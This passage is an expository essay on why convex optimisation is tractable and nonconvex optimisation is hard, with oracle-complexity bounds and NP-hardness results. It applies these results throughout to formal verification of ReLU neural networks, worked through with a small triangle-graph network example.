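# Convex and nonconvex optimisation: why one is tractable and the other hard, and what follows for verifying neural networks

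## Convex sets, epigraphs and the verification question

Mathematical optimisation is the study of how to choose, from a set of permitted options, one that makes some number as small or as large as possible. For example, a company might choose delivery routes to minimise cost, an engineer the dimensions of a beam to minimise weight, or a statistician the coefficients of a model to minimise error. These problems are either convex or nonconvex. Software can usually solve a convex problem with thousands of variables and prove that the answer is optimal. No known general method does the same for nonconvex problems in reasonable time, and there are strong reasons to think that none exists.

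A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes on examples until the function does something useful, such as recognising road signs. Verifying a network means proving that no input in a given region produces an unacceptable output. This amounts to bounding the worst value the network can produce over that region, which is generally a nonconvex problem.

### Optimisation problems and their minima

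Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, in *Convex Optimization*, write an optimisation problem in a standard form:

minimise f0(x) subject to fi(x) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m and hi(x) = 0 for i = 1, …, p.

Here x is a list of n real numbers, f0 is the objective, and the fi and hi are the constraint functions. The feasible set is the set of all x that satisfy the constraints. For example, if x is a single number, the objective is x² and the only constraint is 1 − x ≤ 0, then the feasible set is all x ≥ 1, and the minimum is 1, at x = 1. Maximising f is the same as minimising −f, so maximisation needs no separate treatment.

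A global minimum is the lowest value over the whole feasible set. A local minimum is lowest only among nearby feasible points. The function v(x) = min{|x + 1|, |x − 1| + 0.5} has one of each. Its graph has one valley that reaches 0 at x = −1 and another that reaches 0.5 at x = 1, separated by a ridge of height 1.25 at x = 0.25. A method that starts at x = 2 and always moves downhill stops at x = 1, and nothing about the function near that point shows that a lower valley exists.

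### Convex sets and convex functions

A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. In symbols, whenever x and y are in the set and θ is between 0 and 1, the weighted average θx + (1 − θ)y is also in the set. Solid discs and solid cubes are convex. A crescent is not, and neither is the set of numbers with |x| ≥ 1, since it contains −1 and 1 but not 0. The intersection of convex sets is always convex, but their union usually is not.

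The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it. The hull of two points is the segment between them, and the hull of the four corners of a square is the filled square.

A function f on a convex set is convex if the chord between any two points of its graph lies on or above the graph:

f(θx + (1 − θ)y) ≤ θf(x) + (1 − θ)f(y).

The absolute value |x| passes this test. The function v above fails it because the chord from (−1, 0) to (1, 0.5) is below the graph at x = 0, where the chord has height 0.25 and v(0) = 1. A function is concave if its negative is convex. Linear functions, with or without an added constant, are both convex and concave. A sum of convex functions is convex, and a convex function stays convex when a linear expression replaces its argument. So |x1 − x2| is convex in the pair (x1, x2), and a sum of such terms is convex as well.

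### Epigraphs link the two

The epigraph of a function f is the set of points (x, t) on or above its graph, where t ≥ f(x). The hypograph is the set of points on or below the graph, where t ≤ f(x). The epigraph of |x| is a filled V, which is convex because it is the intersection of the half-planes t ≥ x and t ≥ −x. The hypograph of |x| is not convex, because it contains (−1, 1) and (1, 1) but not their midpoint (0, 1). If x is restricted to the interval from −1 to 1, the convex hull of the hypograph is the set of all points over that interval with t ≤ 1.

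A function is convex exactly when its epigraph is a convex set. The proof in *Notes for Lecture 2* needs only the two definitions. Suppose first that f is convex, and take two points (x, s) and (y, t) of the epigraph, so that s ≥ f(x) and t ≥ f(y). Then

f(θx + (1 − θ)y) ≤ θf(x) + (1 − θ)f(y) ≤ θs + (1 − θ)t,

and this puts the weighted average of the two points in the epigraph. For the converse, suppose that the epigraph is convex. The points (x, f(x)) and (y, f(y)) belong to it, hence so does their weighted average, and to write out what that membership means is to write the chord inequality. Turned upside down, the same argument shows that a function is concave exactly when its hypograph is convex.

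A smooth convex function lies on or above each of its tangent lines, so its value and slope at a single point give a lower bound everywhere. For example, the tangent to x² at x = 1 is 2x − 1, and x² is never below it because the difference is (x − 1)². The value and slope of v at a single point do not give such a bound.

### Why a local minimum of a convex problem is global

A convex problem asks for the minimum of a convex function f over a convex feasible set. Suppose x is a local minimum, so that no feasible point within some distance R of x has a lower value. Suppose also, for contradiction, that a feasible point y somewhere else has f(y) < f(x). Move a small fraction θ > 0 of the way from x towards y, to z = (1 − θ)x + θy. The point z is feasible because the feasible set is convex. Convexity of f then gives

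f(z) ≤ (1 − θ)f(x) + θf(y) < f(x).

For small enough θ the point z is within R of x, which contradicts the choice of x. So no such y exists.

The proof uses each convexity assumption once, and both are necessary. The nonconvex function v has a local minimum that is not global, even though its domain, the whole real line, is convex. The convex function |x − 0.5| also has one over the nonconvex set |x| ≥ 1. Its value at x = −1 is 1.5 and every nearby feasible point has a higher value, but the global minimum is 0.5, at x = 1.

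Any minimisation problem can be rewritten with a linear objective. Instead of minimising f(x), minimise a single number t subject to (x, t) lying in the epigraph of f, with x still feasible. This is called the epigraph form. The smallest possible t is the minimum of f over the feasible x, and all the difficulty now comes from the shape of the feasible set. For example, minimising |x − 0.5| becomes minimising t subject to t ≥ x − 0.5 and t ≥ 0.5 − x. The objective and both constraints are linear, so this is a linear program, the simplest type of convex problem, and standard software includes fast algorithms for solving it.

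The way constraints are written also matters. In the conditions x1/(1 + x2²) ≤ 0 and (x1 + x2)² = 0, the first function is not convex and the second is not linear. Yet together they describe a half-line, which is convex and can also be written as x1 ≤ 0 and x1 + x2 = 0. Software that checks the formulas would reject the first version and accept the second.

### ReLU networks and the verification question

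*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function. The layer takes an input vector x, computes Ax + b and applies the activation to the result. A feed-forward network is a chain of layers in which each layer's output is the next layer's input. In a ReLU network, each layer either applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to each entry separately or has no activation, as is usually the case for the last layer. A neuron is one entry of a layer, with its weights and its activation.

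Bollig works out a network with three ReLUs that computes the larger of two numbers:

max(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2).

The last two terms always add up to x2, so this pair of ReLUs carries a value through the layer unchanged. He also gives a second network of the same shape with less tidy weights, and lists three of its outputs: 3.049 at (3, 2), 9.026 at (4, 9) and 92.79 at (4, 93). All three are close to the maximum of the two inputs, but at (10, 0) the same weights give 10.853, an error about four times the largest of those three. Testing more points might find a larger error, but it can't show that none exists.

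Some kinds of correctness cannot be proved, because nobody can define mathematically when a picture shows a dog. Bollig points out that other properties can be stated exactly. The main one is robustness, which means that small changes to a given image do not change the network's answer. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) formulates robustness as an optimisation problem. The network produces one score per class, and the margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. The problem is to minimise this margin over all rivals and all permitted inputs, which are commonly the images in which each pixel differs from the original by at most ε. If the minimum is positive, the network is robust around that image.

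The input region is a box, in which each input can vary within its own interval, and a box is convex. The nonconvexity comes from the network. Salman and colleagues treat every neuron's input and output as separate variables, constrained by the equation output = ReLU(input). The graph of ReLU is a bent line that contains (−1, 0) and (1, 1) but not their midpoint (0, 0.5), so the feasible set is not convex. ReLU is a convex function, so its epigraph is convex, but the equation confines the variables to the graph.

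Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, states the verification question in the form used from here on. Given a network with a single output g(x), a box X and a threshold τ, is g(x) ≤ τ for every x in X? If so, the network is safe. If not, some x in X has g(x) > τ, and anyone can check this witness by running the network once. The network is therefore safe exactly when the maximum of g over X is at most τ. The robustness problem also fits this form, with g defined for each rival as the rival's score minus the correct one, and the question is whether each g stays below zero.

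### P, NP, coNP and reductions

Complexity theory measures how the number of steps needed to answer a yes-or-no question grows with the length n of the input. Here the input is the network, box and threshold, written in binary. A problem is in P if some algorithm always answers it within a number of steps that is polynomial in n, such as n³. At n = 100, n³ is a million but 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, so theorists treat polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible".

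A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that can be checked quickly, even if no one knows a quick way to find it. The problem "Does some input in the box push the output above τ?" is in NP. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), which studies ReLU networks four neurons wide, gives the argument: guess an input, run the network on it exactly, and check the output. This works only if some suitable input can be written without too many digits. For ReLU networks, one can be whenever the answer is yes, because the network is linear once we fix which neurons are on and which are off, and a linear program with a solution always has one that is short to write down.

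A problem is in coNP if every "no" has a short proof. "Is the output at most τ for every input in the box?" is in coNP, since one bad input proves the answer is "no". A "yes" has no obvious short proof, because it is a claim about infinitely many points. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes searching for an input from confirming a bound. For narrow networks with a single input between 0 and 1, its search problem (does the output hit zero anywhere?) is in NP, and the problem of confirming a bound on the whole interval is in coNP. Much of the verification literature is less precise about this distinction. When Salman and colleagues call verification NP-complete, the statement fits the search for a bad input. The distinction makes little difference to how hard the problem is, because an algorithm that decides one question decides the other by swapping yes and no. It does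 affect what evidence a verifier can give for its answer, since a bad input is easy to provide but a proof of safety may be enormous.

A reduction from problem A to problem B turns each instance of A, in polynomial time, into an instance of B with the same answer. A fast method for B would then give a fast method for A, so if A is hard, B is too. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions, each an "or" of three variables or their negations. The reduction turns such a list into a network whose output stays at or above ½ on the whole interval exactly when no assignment works. A method that could always confirm such bounds quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

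A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. If any NP-hard problem had a polynomial-time algorithm, then P would equal NP. Most researchers believe the two differ, but nobody has proved it.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a region and a condition, and returns "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown". It is sound if it never returns "safe" for an unsafe network. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every instance. According to Soltanalian, this means it must either produce an input that violates the condition or prove that there is none.

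Either property is easy to achieve alone. A program that always reports "unknown" is sound but useless. One that tries a million random inputs and reports "safe" when none of them fails is not sound, although it is very often right.

Useful verifiers are sound, but not all are complete. Salman and colleagues divide the field into exact verifiers, which take exponential time, and relaxed ones, which are fast but incomplete because they solve an easier convex problem instead of the original. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) makes the same distinction and says that a complete verifier must split the problem into exponentially many cases in the worst case. "Must" is a little too strong, because NP-completeness rules out a polynomial-time method only if P ≠ NP, and even then the running time could fall between polynomial and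 exponential. However, all known complete verifiers take exponential time in the worst case.

### The triangle network

A small example makes all this concrete. Soltanalian notes that any graph, in the sense of a set of vertices joined by edges, gives rise to a ReLU network. Each vertex i gets an input xi between 0 and 1, and each edge between i and j gets two neurons, ReLU(xi − xj) and ReLU(xj − xi). The output is the sum of all the neurons. Since at most one neuron of a pair is positive, and it then equals the size of the difference, ReLU(d) + ReLU(−d) = |d|. For a triangle, with three vertices and three edges, the network has six ReLUs and computes

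g(x) = |x1 − x2| + |x2 − x3| + |x1 − x3| on the cube [0, 1]³.

At x = (0.2, 0.7, 0.4), the six neurons receive ±0.5, ±0.3 and ±0.2. The three with negative inputs output zero, and the outputs of the other three sum to 1.

The minimum and maximum are easy to find by hand for this one graph. Let a be the smallest of the three inputs, b the middle one and c the largest. Then g = (b − a) + (c − b) + (c − a) = 2(c − a). So g has its minimum, 0, wherever all three inputs are equal, and its maximum, 2, wherever one input is 0 and another is 1.

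| x | \|x1 − x2\| | \|x2 − x3\| | \|x1 − x3\| | g(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.2, 0.7, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 0.4) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 |

Other graphs have no such shortcut, but an argument by Soltanalian still applies. When the other inputs are held fixed, g is convex in any single input, so moving that input to 0 or 1, whichever gives the larger value, never lowers g. Doing this for each input in turn leads to a corner of the cube. At a corner, g counts the edges between the vertices at 0 and the vertices at 1, so its maximum is the largest number of edges that can be cut by splitting the vertices into two groups. For a triangle that number is 2, since two of the three vertices must share a group. Finding this number for graphs in general is the maximum-cut problem, which is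 NP-hard.

Minimising g is easy for any graph. As a sum of convex terms g is convex, and for the triangle the epigraph form is a linear program:

minimise t12 + t23 + t13 subject to tij ≥ xi − xj and tij ≥ xj − xi for each edge, with 0 ≤ xi ≤ 1.

Maximising with the same constraints gives no finite answer, because the t's can grow without limit. Maximisation needs an upper bound, tij ≤ |xi − xj|, which means that tij ≤ xi − xj *or* tij ≤ xj − xi. This condition defines a union of half-spaces, which is not convex, whereas the lower bound used for minimisation defines an intersection of half-spaces, which is. Maximising g as a whole means finding the highest point of its hypograph, and the table shows that this set is not convex either. The points (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) both reach height 2, but g is 0 at their midpoint (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so the hypograph contains two points at height 2 but not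 the point halfway between them.

On the triangle, a method that climbs uphill cannot get stuck while g is below 2, because some small change to the inputs always raises it. It can get stuck on a square, which has four vertices in a ring. With the inputs at (0, 0, 1, 1), the corresponding network outputs 2, and no nearby point of the box gives a higher output. A method that makes small changes and accepts only improvements stops there, although the maximum is 4, at (0, 1, 0, 1).

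The property to verify for the triangle network is g(x) ≤ 2.7 for every x in the cube. It holds, because the maximum of g over the cube is 2. If the threshold were 1.9, the single input (0, 1, 0) would be a witness that the property fails. With 2.7 there is no such witness, so a verifier has to prove an upper bound on g of 2.7 or lower over the whole cube. Bounding each of the three terms separately by 1 gives an upper bound of 3, which is too loose.

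## Counting function evaluations for convex and nonconvex problems

Evaluating a function at enough points can also bound it over a whole box, provided its value cannot change too quickly between those points. The number of points needed depends heavily on whether the function is convex. With ten variables, a convex function can require about a hundred evaluations, while a nonconvex one can require 10²⁰.

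### The oracle model

Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin developed the standard way of counting evaluations in the 1970s and set it out in a book in 1983. In their model, an algorithm is given the feasible set and a class of functions containing the objective f, but not f itself. The class might be the convex functions on a cube with slope at most 2. The algorithm can get more information only from an oracle, a black box that takes a point x and returns information about f at x. A zeroth-order oracle returns the value f(x), and a first-order oracle also returns a slope.

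Nemirovski (1994), in *Information-Based Complexity of Convex Programming*, defines a method as a set of rules for choosing each query from the replies so far, deciding when to stop, and turning the replies into an answer. The rules can be any functions, even ones that no computer could evaluate in a reasonable time, because the model counts only queries. The error of an answer is the function's value there minus its minimum. The complexity of a class of functions is the smallest number of queries with which some method can guarantee an error of at most ε for every function in the class.

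The guarantee has to cover a whole class of functions because, for any single function, an algorithm that simply outputs that function's minimiser has zero error and needs no queries (Li, 2026, *Oracle Complexity Lower Bounds*). The oracle also has to be local, which means that its reply at x depends only on how f behaves near x. Where a function has a kink, several slopes are valid, and a non-local oracle could use its choice among them to reveal where the minimum is (Braun, Guzmán and Pokutta, 2014, *Lower Bounds on the Oracle Complexity of Nonsmooth Convex Optimization*).

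Lower bounds in this model come from limited information, not limited computing power, so they hold whether or not P equals NP.

### Without convexity, grid search is optimal

Consider all functions on the unit box [0, 1]ⁿ that satisfy

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · maxᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|.

If no coordinate moves by more than δ, the function's value changes by at most Lδ, where L is a Lipschitz constant. Nesterov (2012), in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, proves that minimising such functions to accuracy ε takes at least about (L/2ε)ⁿ value queries. The proof uses a resisting oracle, which gives the least helpful replies it can. The function is constructed to fit those replies only after the method has stopped.

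Divide the box into pⁿ small cubes with sides of length 1/p, and let the oracle return 0 at every query. Suppose the method stops after fewer than pⁿ queries, counting its final answer as one of them. Each query is in the interior of at most one small cube, so at least one cube has no query in its interior. Let c be the centre of that cube, and define

f(x) = min{0, L · maxᵢ |xᵢ − cᵢ| − L/(2p)}.

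This function is 0 outside the cube and dips to −L/(2p) at c. It belongs to the class and agrees with every reply, so the method would have made the same queries if f had been fixed from the start. The method's answer has value 0, so its error is L/(2p). Any method that guarantees a smaller error must therefore make at least pⁿ queries. Setting p = L/(2ε), when that is a whole number, gives the bound.

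Grid search matches this worst-case lower bound on evaluations, apart from rounding. It evaluates the function at the centre of each of the pⁿ cubes and returns the centre with the lowest value. The true minimiser is within 1/(2p) of some centre in every coordinate, so the value at that centre is at most L/(2p) above the minimum. Choosing p as L/(2ε) rounded up to a whole number therefore keeps the error to at most ε.

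For n = 10, L = 2 and ε = 0.01, L/(2ε) is 100, so the bound is 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ queries. At a billion queries per second, that would take about 3,200 years.

Random queries do not avoid this problem. If the dip is in a cube chosen at random, every reply is 0 until a query lands in that cube, and N queries find it with probability at most N/pⁿ. With the numbers above, a billion random tests have at most one chance in 10¹¹ of finding it. Querying slopes doesn't help either, because f is flat outside the cube. Smoothness reduces the number of queries needed, but that number is still exponential in n. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) cites a lower bound from Nemirovski and Yudin that grows like (1/ε)^(n/k) when the first k derivatives of f are all Lipschitz and the oracle returns every derivative. With k = 2, n = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is on the order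 of 10¹⁰ queries.

Grid search works well when there are few variables. For the triangle network, the property to prove is g(x) ≤ 2.7 on [0, 1]³. Each of the three terms |xᵢ − xⱼ| in g changes by at most 2δ when no input moves by more than δ, so L = 6 is a valid constant. With p = 2, there are eight cubes, whose centres have coordinates 0.25 or 0.75. At these centres g is either 0 or 1, and every point of the box is within 0.25 of a centre in each coordinate, so g(x) ≤ 1 + 6 × 0.25 = 2.5 everywhere. Eight evaluations are therefore enough to prove the property. For a network with 100 inputs, even two cubes per side would require 2¹⁰⁰ evaluations, or about 10³⁰.

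### A subgradient rules out half of the space

The proof of the grid bound fails for convex functions if the oracle also returns slopes. A convex function never goes below its tangents, so a value of 0 with slope 0 at a single point would prove that 0 is the global minimum.

Functions with kinks do not have a unique tangent everywhere, so the general theory uses subgradients. A vector s is a subgradient of f at x if

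f(y) ≥ f(x) + s · (y − x) for every y in the domain,

where the dot multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. For |x| at x = 0, every number from −1 to 1 is a subgradient.

Bubeck (2015), in *Convex Optimization: Algorithms and Complexity*, obtains subgradients from the epigraph. The point (x, f(x)) is on the boundary of the epigraph, which is a convex set, so some hyperplane passes through that point and has the whole epigraph on one side. In symbols, there are a vector a and a number b, not both zero, such that

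a · x + b f(x) ≥ a · y + b t for every (y, t) with t ≥ f(y).

Since t can be arbitrarily large, b cannot be positive. If x is in the interior of the domain, b cannot be zero either, because moving y slightly in the direction of a would then violate the inequality. Setting t = f(y) and dividing by |b| shows that a/|b| is a subgradient. So a subgradient is the slope of a hyperplane that supports the epigraph from below, and a convex function has one at every interior point of its domain.

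A single reply therefore gives information about the whole domain. If s · (y − x) > 0, then f(y) > f(x), so the algorithm can discard every such y as a possible minimiser. For example, the triangle network g has value 1 and subgradient (−2, 2, 0) at (0.2, 0.7, 0.4), which rules out every input with x₂ − x₁ > 0.5 as a minimiser. This gives no upper bound on the maximum of g, which verification requires, because a subgradient bounds a convex function only from below.

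### The centre-of-gravity method

In one dimension, discarding half-spaces becomes bisection, which queries the midpoint of the interval, keeps the half on the downhill side, and repeats. Nemirovski shows that for convex functions with values between 0 and V, bisection reaches accuracy ε in log₂(V/ε) queries, rounded up, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With V = 2 and ε = 0.01, bisection takes 8 queries, whereas grid search on an interval of length 1 with L = 2 takes 100. He adds that the method should return the best point it has queried rather than the last midpoint, because the function may rise steeply between a minimiser and the last midpoint, even though the two are close.

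A. Yu. Levin and Donald Newman independently extended bisection to n dimensions in 1965. Their centre-of-gravity method keeps a region that is certain to contain a minimiser, starting with the whole feasible set, and repeats the following steps:

1. Compute the centre of gravity c of the current region.
2. Query the oracle at c to get the value f(c) and a subgradient s.
3. Discard every x in the region with s · (x − c) > 0.

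When it stops, it returns the best of the points it has queried.

Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that any hyperplane through the centre of gravity of a convex region leaves at least 1/e of the volume, about 37%, on each side. Each query at the centre of gravity therefore removes at least that fraction of the remaining volume, and after t queries at most (1 − 1/e)ᵗ ≈ 0.63ᵗ of the original volume is left. This bound holds in every dimension.

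The remaining step is to turn a small volume into a small error, and this uses convexity again. Let Δ be the difference between the largest and smallest values of f on the feasible set X, and let x* be a minimiser. Shrink X towards x* by a factor α, so that each x in X moves to (1 − α)x* + αx. The shrunken copy has αⁿ times the volume of X. By the chord inequality, f is at most αΔ above its minimum everywhere in the copy. Once 0.63ᵗ is smaller than αⁿ, the remaining region is too small to contain the copy, so the method has discarded some point of it. A method that discards a point has just queried a centre with a lower value, so the best point found is also within αΔ of the minimum. Setting α = ε/Δ shows that

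t > n · ln(Δ/ε) / 0.459

queries suffice, where 0.459 is −ln(1 − 1/e).

For n = 10, L = 2 and ε = 0.01 on the unit box, Δ is at most 2, and the formula gives 10 × 5.298 / 0.459 ≈ 115.5, so 116 queries are enough. *Cutting-plane Methods* (2026), lecture notes from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC), rounds the constant to get a simpler formula, which gives 159. The notes also include a sharper form of Grünbaum's theorem, with (n/(n+1))ⁿ in place of 1/e. For n = 10 this is 0.386, which lowers the count from 116 to 109.

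Nemirovski and Yudin proved that no method can do much better, since for small enough ε every method needs at least a constant times n log(1/ε) queries. Braun and colleagues later gave a different proof, using families of convex functions in which no two members share a near-optimal point, so that finding such a point means identifying the function. They show that identifying the function is as hard as guessing a hidden string of bits, and that each reply reveals little of the string on average. Their bound also covers randomised algorithms and algorithms that know the probability with which each function occurs.

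A method that makes few queries can still take a long time to run. Bubeck notes that there is no efficient procedure for computing a centre of gravity exactly in general, although randomised algorithms can approximate it. The ellipsoid method avoids this problem by replacing the region left after each cut with the smallest ellipsoid that contains it. Simple formulas give the new centre and shape. However, each step shrinks the volume by a factor of only about e^(−1/(2n)), a reduction of about 5% for n = 10. The number of steps grows like n² log(1/ε), and Bubeck's bound comes to about 1,290 for the same example. The method needs only an oracle that separates points from the feasible set, and this fact underlies a general equivalence between separation and optimisation. Bubeck says that the ellipsoid method is almost never used in practice, because it is usually about as slow as in the worst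 case.

### Subgradient descent

Subgradient descent stores only the current point. It takes a step of size η against the subgradient, moves to the nearest feasible point if the step has left the feasible set, and repeats. A step can increase f. The proof in Princeton University's *Oracle complexity of Lipschitz convex functions* tracks the distance to a minimiser x* instead. Let L now bound the ordinary Euclidean length of every subgradient, and let R be the distance from the starting point to x*. Expanding the square and using the subgradient inequality gives

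‖xₛ₊₁ − x*‖² ≤ ‖xₛ − x*‖² − 2η(f(xₛ) − f(x*)) + η²L².

Since x* is feasible, moving back to the feasible set cannot increase the distance to x*, so the inequality still holds after that step. Summing it over t steps and dividing by 2ηt shows that the average error is at most R²/(2ηt) + ηL²/2. Setting η = R/(L√t) makes this bound RL/√t. The error at the best point is no larger than the average, so (LR/ε)² queries are enough to reduce it to ε, and n does not appear in the formula.

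On the unit box, the bound depends on the dimension n through R, the distance from the centre to the farthest corner, and grows in proportion to n. In ten dimensions, R = √10/2 ≈ 1.58, so with L = 2 and ε = 0.01 the bound is 100,000 queries, far more than the centre-of-gravity method needs.

If the distance stays fixed as n grows, subgradient descent can need fewer queries than the centre-of-gravity method. On a ball of radius 1 with the same L and ε, subgradient descent from the centre needs 40,000 queries whatever the dimension. The centre-of-gravity bound is about 13n, which exceeds 40,000 once n is above roughly 3,000. Each step of subgradient descent on a ball also takes only time proportional to n.

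| Functions on the unit box, n = 10, L = 2, ε = 0.01 | Method | Queries that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz | Grid search | 10²⁰ |
| Lipschitz and convex | Centre of gravity | 116 |
| Lipschitz and convex | Ellipsoid | about 1,290 |
| Lipschitz and convex | Subgradient descent | 100,000 |

The rate of subgradient descent is also optimal when the dimension is high enough. Li's proof uses the function L · max(x₁, …, x_{T+1}), where T is the number of queries. Each query returns a subgradient that points along a single coordinate, so a method that starts at the origin and moves only in directions it has already seen can change at most T of the T + 1 coordinates. At least one coordinate stays at 0, so the function value is at least 0. But the point whose coordinates are all −R/√(T + 1) is at distance R from the origin and has value −LR/√(T + 1). Such a method therefore needs roughly (LR/ε)²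 queries to reduce the error to ε.

A method could also query in directions it has not seen. To cover that case, Li chooses the hidden coordinate directions while the method runs, much as the resisting oracle does for the grid bound, with each direction at right angles to every point queried so far. This requires at least 2T + 2 dimensions. Ten dimensions are far too few for the bound to apply, so the 116 queries above do not contradict it.

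Smoothness reduces the count further. If the gradient of a convex function (its vector of slopes) changes by at most β per unit of distance, Nesterov's accelerated gradient method needs on the order of R√(β/ε) queries, which is also optimal in high dimensions. *Descending Everest, Part I* (Rudomanov, Fomin and colleagues, 2026) extends these results to convex functions whose curvature can grow with the gradient, up to L₀ plus L₁ times the gradient's length. Earlier experiments had found this pattern in neural network training. The paper's upper and lower bounds are both √(L₀R²/ε) + L₁R queries, up to logarithmic factors.

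### Stationary points of nonconvex functions

Gradient descent also has a guarantee for nonconvex functions, and it does not depend on the dimension. Carmon and colleagues state that gradient descent finds a near-stationary point, where the gradient has length at most ε, within 2LΔ/ε² steps. Here L limits how fast the gradient changes, instead of how fast the value changes, and Δ is the difference between the value of f at the starting point and its lowest value.

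A gradient step of size 1/L lowers the value by at least ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L), where ∇f(x) is the gradient at x. As long as the gradient is longer than ε, each step lowers the value by more than ε²/(2L). The total decrease cannot exceed Δ, so there are at most 2LΔ/ε² such steps. With L = 2, Δ = 2 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 80,000 steps in any dimension.

Carmon and colleagues also prove that this rate is the best possible up to a constant factor, even for randomised methods whose oracle returns every derivative. Convexity helps here too. In *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points II* (2017), they note that accelerated gradient descent finds near-stationary points of smooth convex functions at a rate of ε⁻¹ log(1/ε) instead of ε⁻².

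This does not contradict the exponential bound for global minimisation, because a near-stationary point can be far from optimal. The function with a hidden dip is an example, even if its kinks are rounded off to make it smooth. At almost any point outside the dip the gradient is exactly zero, so gradient descent stops at its first query with no information about where the dip is. A small gradient can also mean a long, gentle slope. If f falls by 0.01 per unit of distance over 100 units, every point on the slope is near-stationary for ε = 0.01, but f is 1 higher at the start than at the end.

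A function can be hard to minimise even if it has only one stationary point. One example is the Chebyshev–Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem. Carmon and colleagues describe a result by Florian Jarre showing that methods that choose their step size by searching along a line need exponentially many steps to get close to this function's minimum value. These methods reach near-stationary points quickly, but the values there can be much higher than the minimum.

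For convex functions, a small gradient does guarantee a small error. The subgradient inequality gives

f(x) − f(x*) ≤ ‖∇f(x)‖ · ‖x − x*‖,

so a gradient of length ε at distance R from a minimiser means an error of at most εR. Nonconvex functions have no such inequality in general. A search that climbs a network's output until the slope vanishes therefore cannot prove that the network is safe. For ReLU networks the 2LΔ/ε² guarantee doesn't strictly apply anyway, because their gradients jump at the kinks.

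### A network's weights are known

The lower bounds all assume that the algorithm can learn about the function only through queries. Bubeck calls this assumption "extremely wasteful" for many applications, because the user has the formula for the objective. In verification, the verifier usually has the formula too, since it has all of the network's weights.

The function with a hidden dip consists of absolute values, maxima and one minimum, so a ReLU network with a few dozen neurons can compute it exactly for n = 10. Someone who can only submit inputs and read outputs may need 10²⁰ queries to find the dip, but anyone who can read the weights can find its centre c in the biases of the first layer without running the network.

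Knowing the weights also helps with the triangle network. The constant L = 6 came from bounding its three terms separately, but g is twice the difference between the largest and smallest inputs, so L = 4 is also valid. At the centre of the cube g = 0, and every other point is within 0.5 of the centre in each coordinate, so g(x) ≤ 4 × 0.5 = 2 everywhere. This bound equals the exact maximum and requires only the evaluation at the centre.

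The grid bound is strong evidence that black-box testing is hard, where only the developer sees the weights, but it does not show that verification is hard for someone who has them. The upper bounds for convex problems still hold when the formula is known, because anyone with the formula can compute the values and slopes that an oracle would return. NP-hardness proofs, which concern computation rather than the number of function evaluations, provide the evidence that nonconvex problems are in general intractable even with a known formula.

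## NP-hardness of nonconvex problems given by explicit formulas

When an algorithm has the full formula for a problem, its running time is the number of steps it takes as a function of the number of bits needed to write the formula down. By this measure, the main types of convex problem have polynomial-time algorithms, under some conditions on precision. But minimising a quadratic function under linear constraints is NP-hard even when the function curves downwards in only one direction.

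### Linear, quadratic and semidefinite programs

A linear program has the form

minimise c · x subject to Ax ≥ b.

A quadratic program has the same kind of constraints but adds a term xᵀQx to the objective, where Q is a symmetric matrix and xᵀQx is the sum of Qᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ over all i and j. In suitably rotated coordinates u₁, …, uₙ, this term becomes λ₁u₁² + … + λₙuₙ², where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of Q. The objective curves upwards along an axis with a positive eigenvalue and downwards along one with a negative eigenvalue, so it is convex exactly when Q has no negative eigenvalues, in which case Q is called positive semidefinite.

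In a semidefinite program, the unknown is a symmetric matrix X. The objective is linear in the entries of X, and the constraints are linear equations and the requirement that X be positive semidefinite, which means vᵀXv ≥ 0 for every vector v. Each of these inequalities is linear in the entries of X, so the feasible set is an intersection of infinitely many half-spaces and therefore convex. Semidefinite programs can also express some curved constraints. For example, the matrix with rows (x₁, x₂) and (x₂, 1) is positive semidefinite exactly when x₁ ≥ x₂².

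The ellipsoid method works for all three types. If the centre of the current ellipsoid violates a constraint, the next cut comes from that constraint. Otherwise it comes from the objective. Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that the method solves linear programs in polynomial time, and that same year he, Kozlov and Tarasov extended the result to convex quadratic programs.

The proof for linear programs depends on the fact that they have short solutions. Pataki and Touzov (2021) state in *How do exponential size solutions arise in semidefinite programming?* that a feasible system of linear inequalities with integer data always has a solution with at most 2n² log n times as many bits as the data. The first ellipsoid therefore needs a radius at most exponential in the input size, and the number of steps depends on the radius only through its logarithm. Once the error is small enough, rounding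 gives the exact optimum.

The number of steps depends on how many digits the coefficients have. *Polynomial-time parametric optimisation* (2023) notes that for any N there is a linear program with two variables and two constraints on which the ellipsoid method takes at least N iterations, with coefficients that grow with N. Nobody knows whether linear programming has an algorithm whose step count is polynomial in the numbers of variables and constraints alone. In practice the ellipsoid method is slow and numerically unstable, as *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Computing the Nucleolus* (2025) notes.

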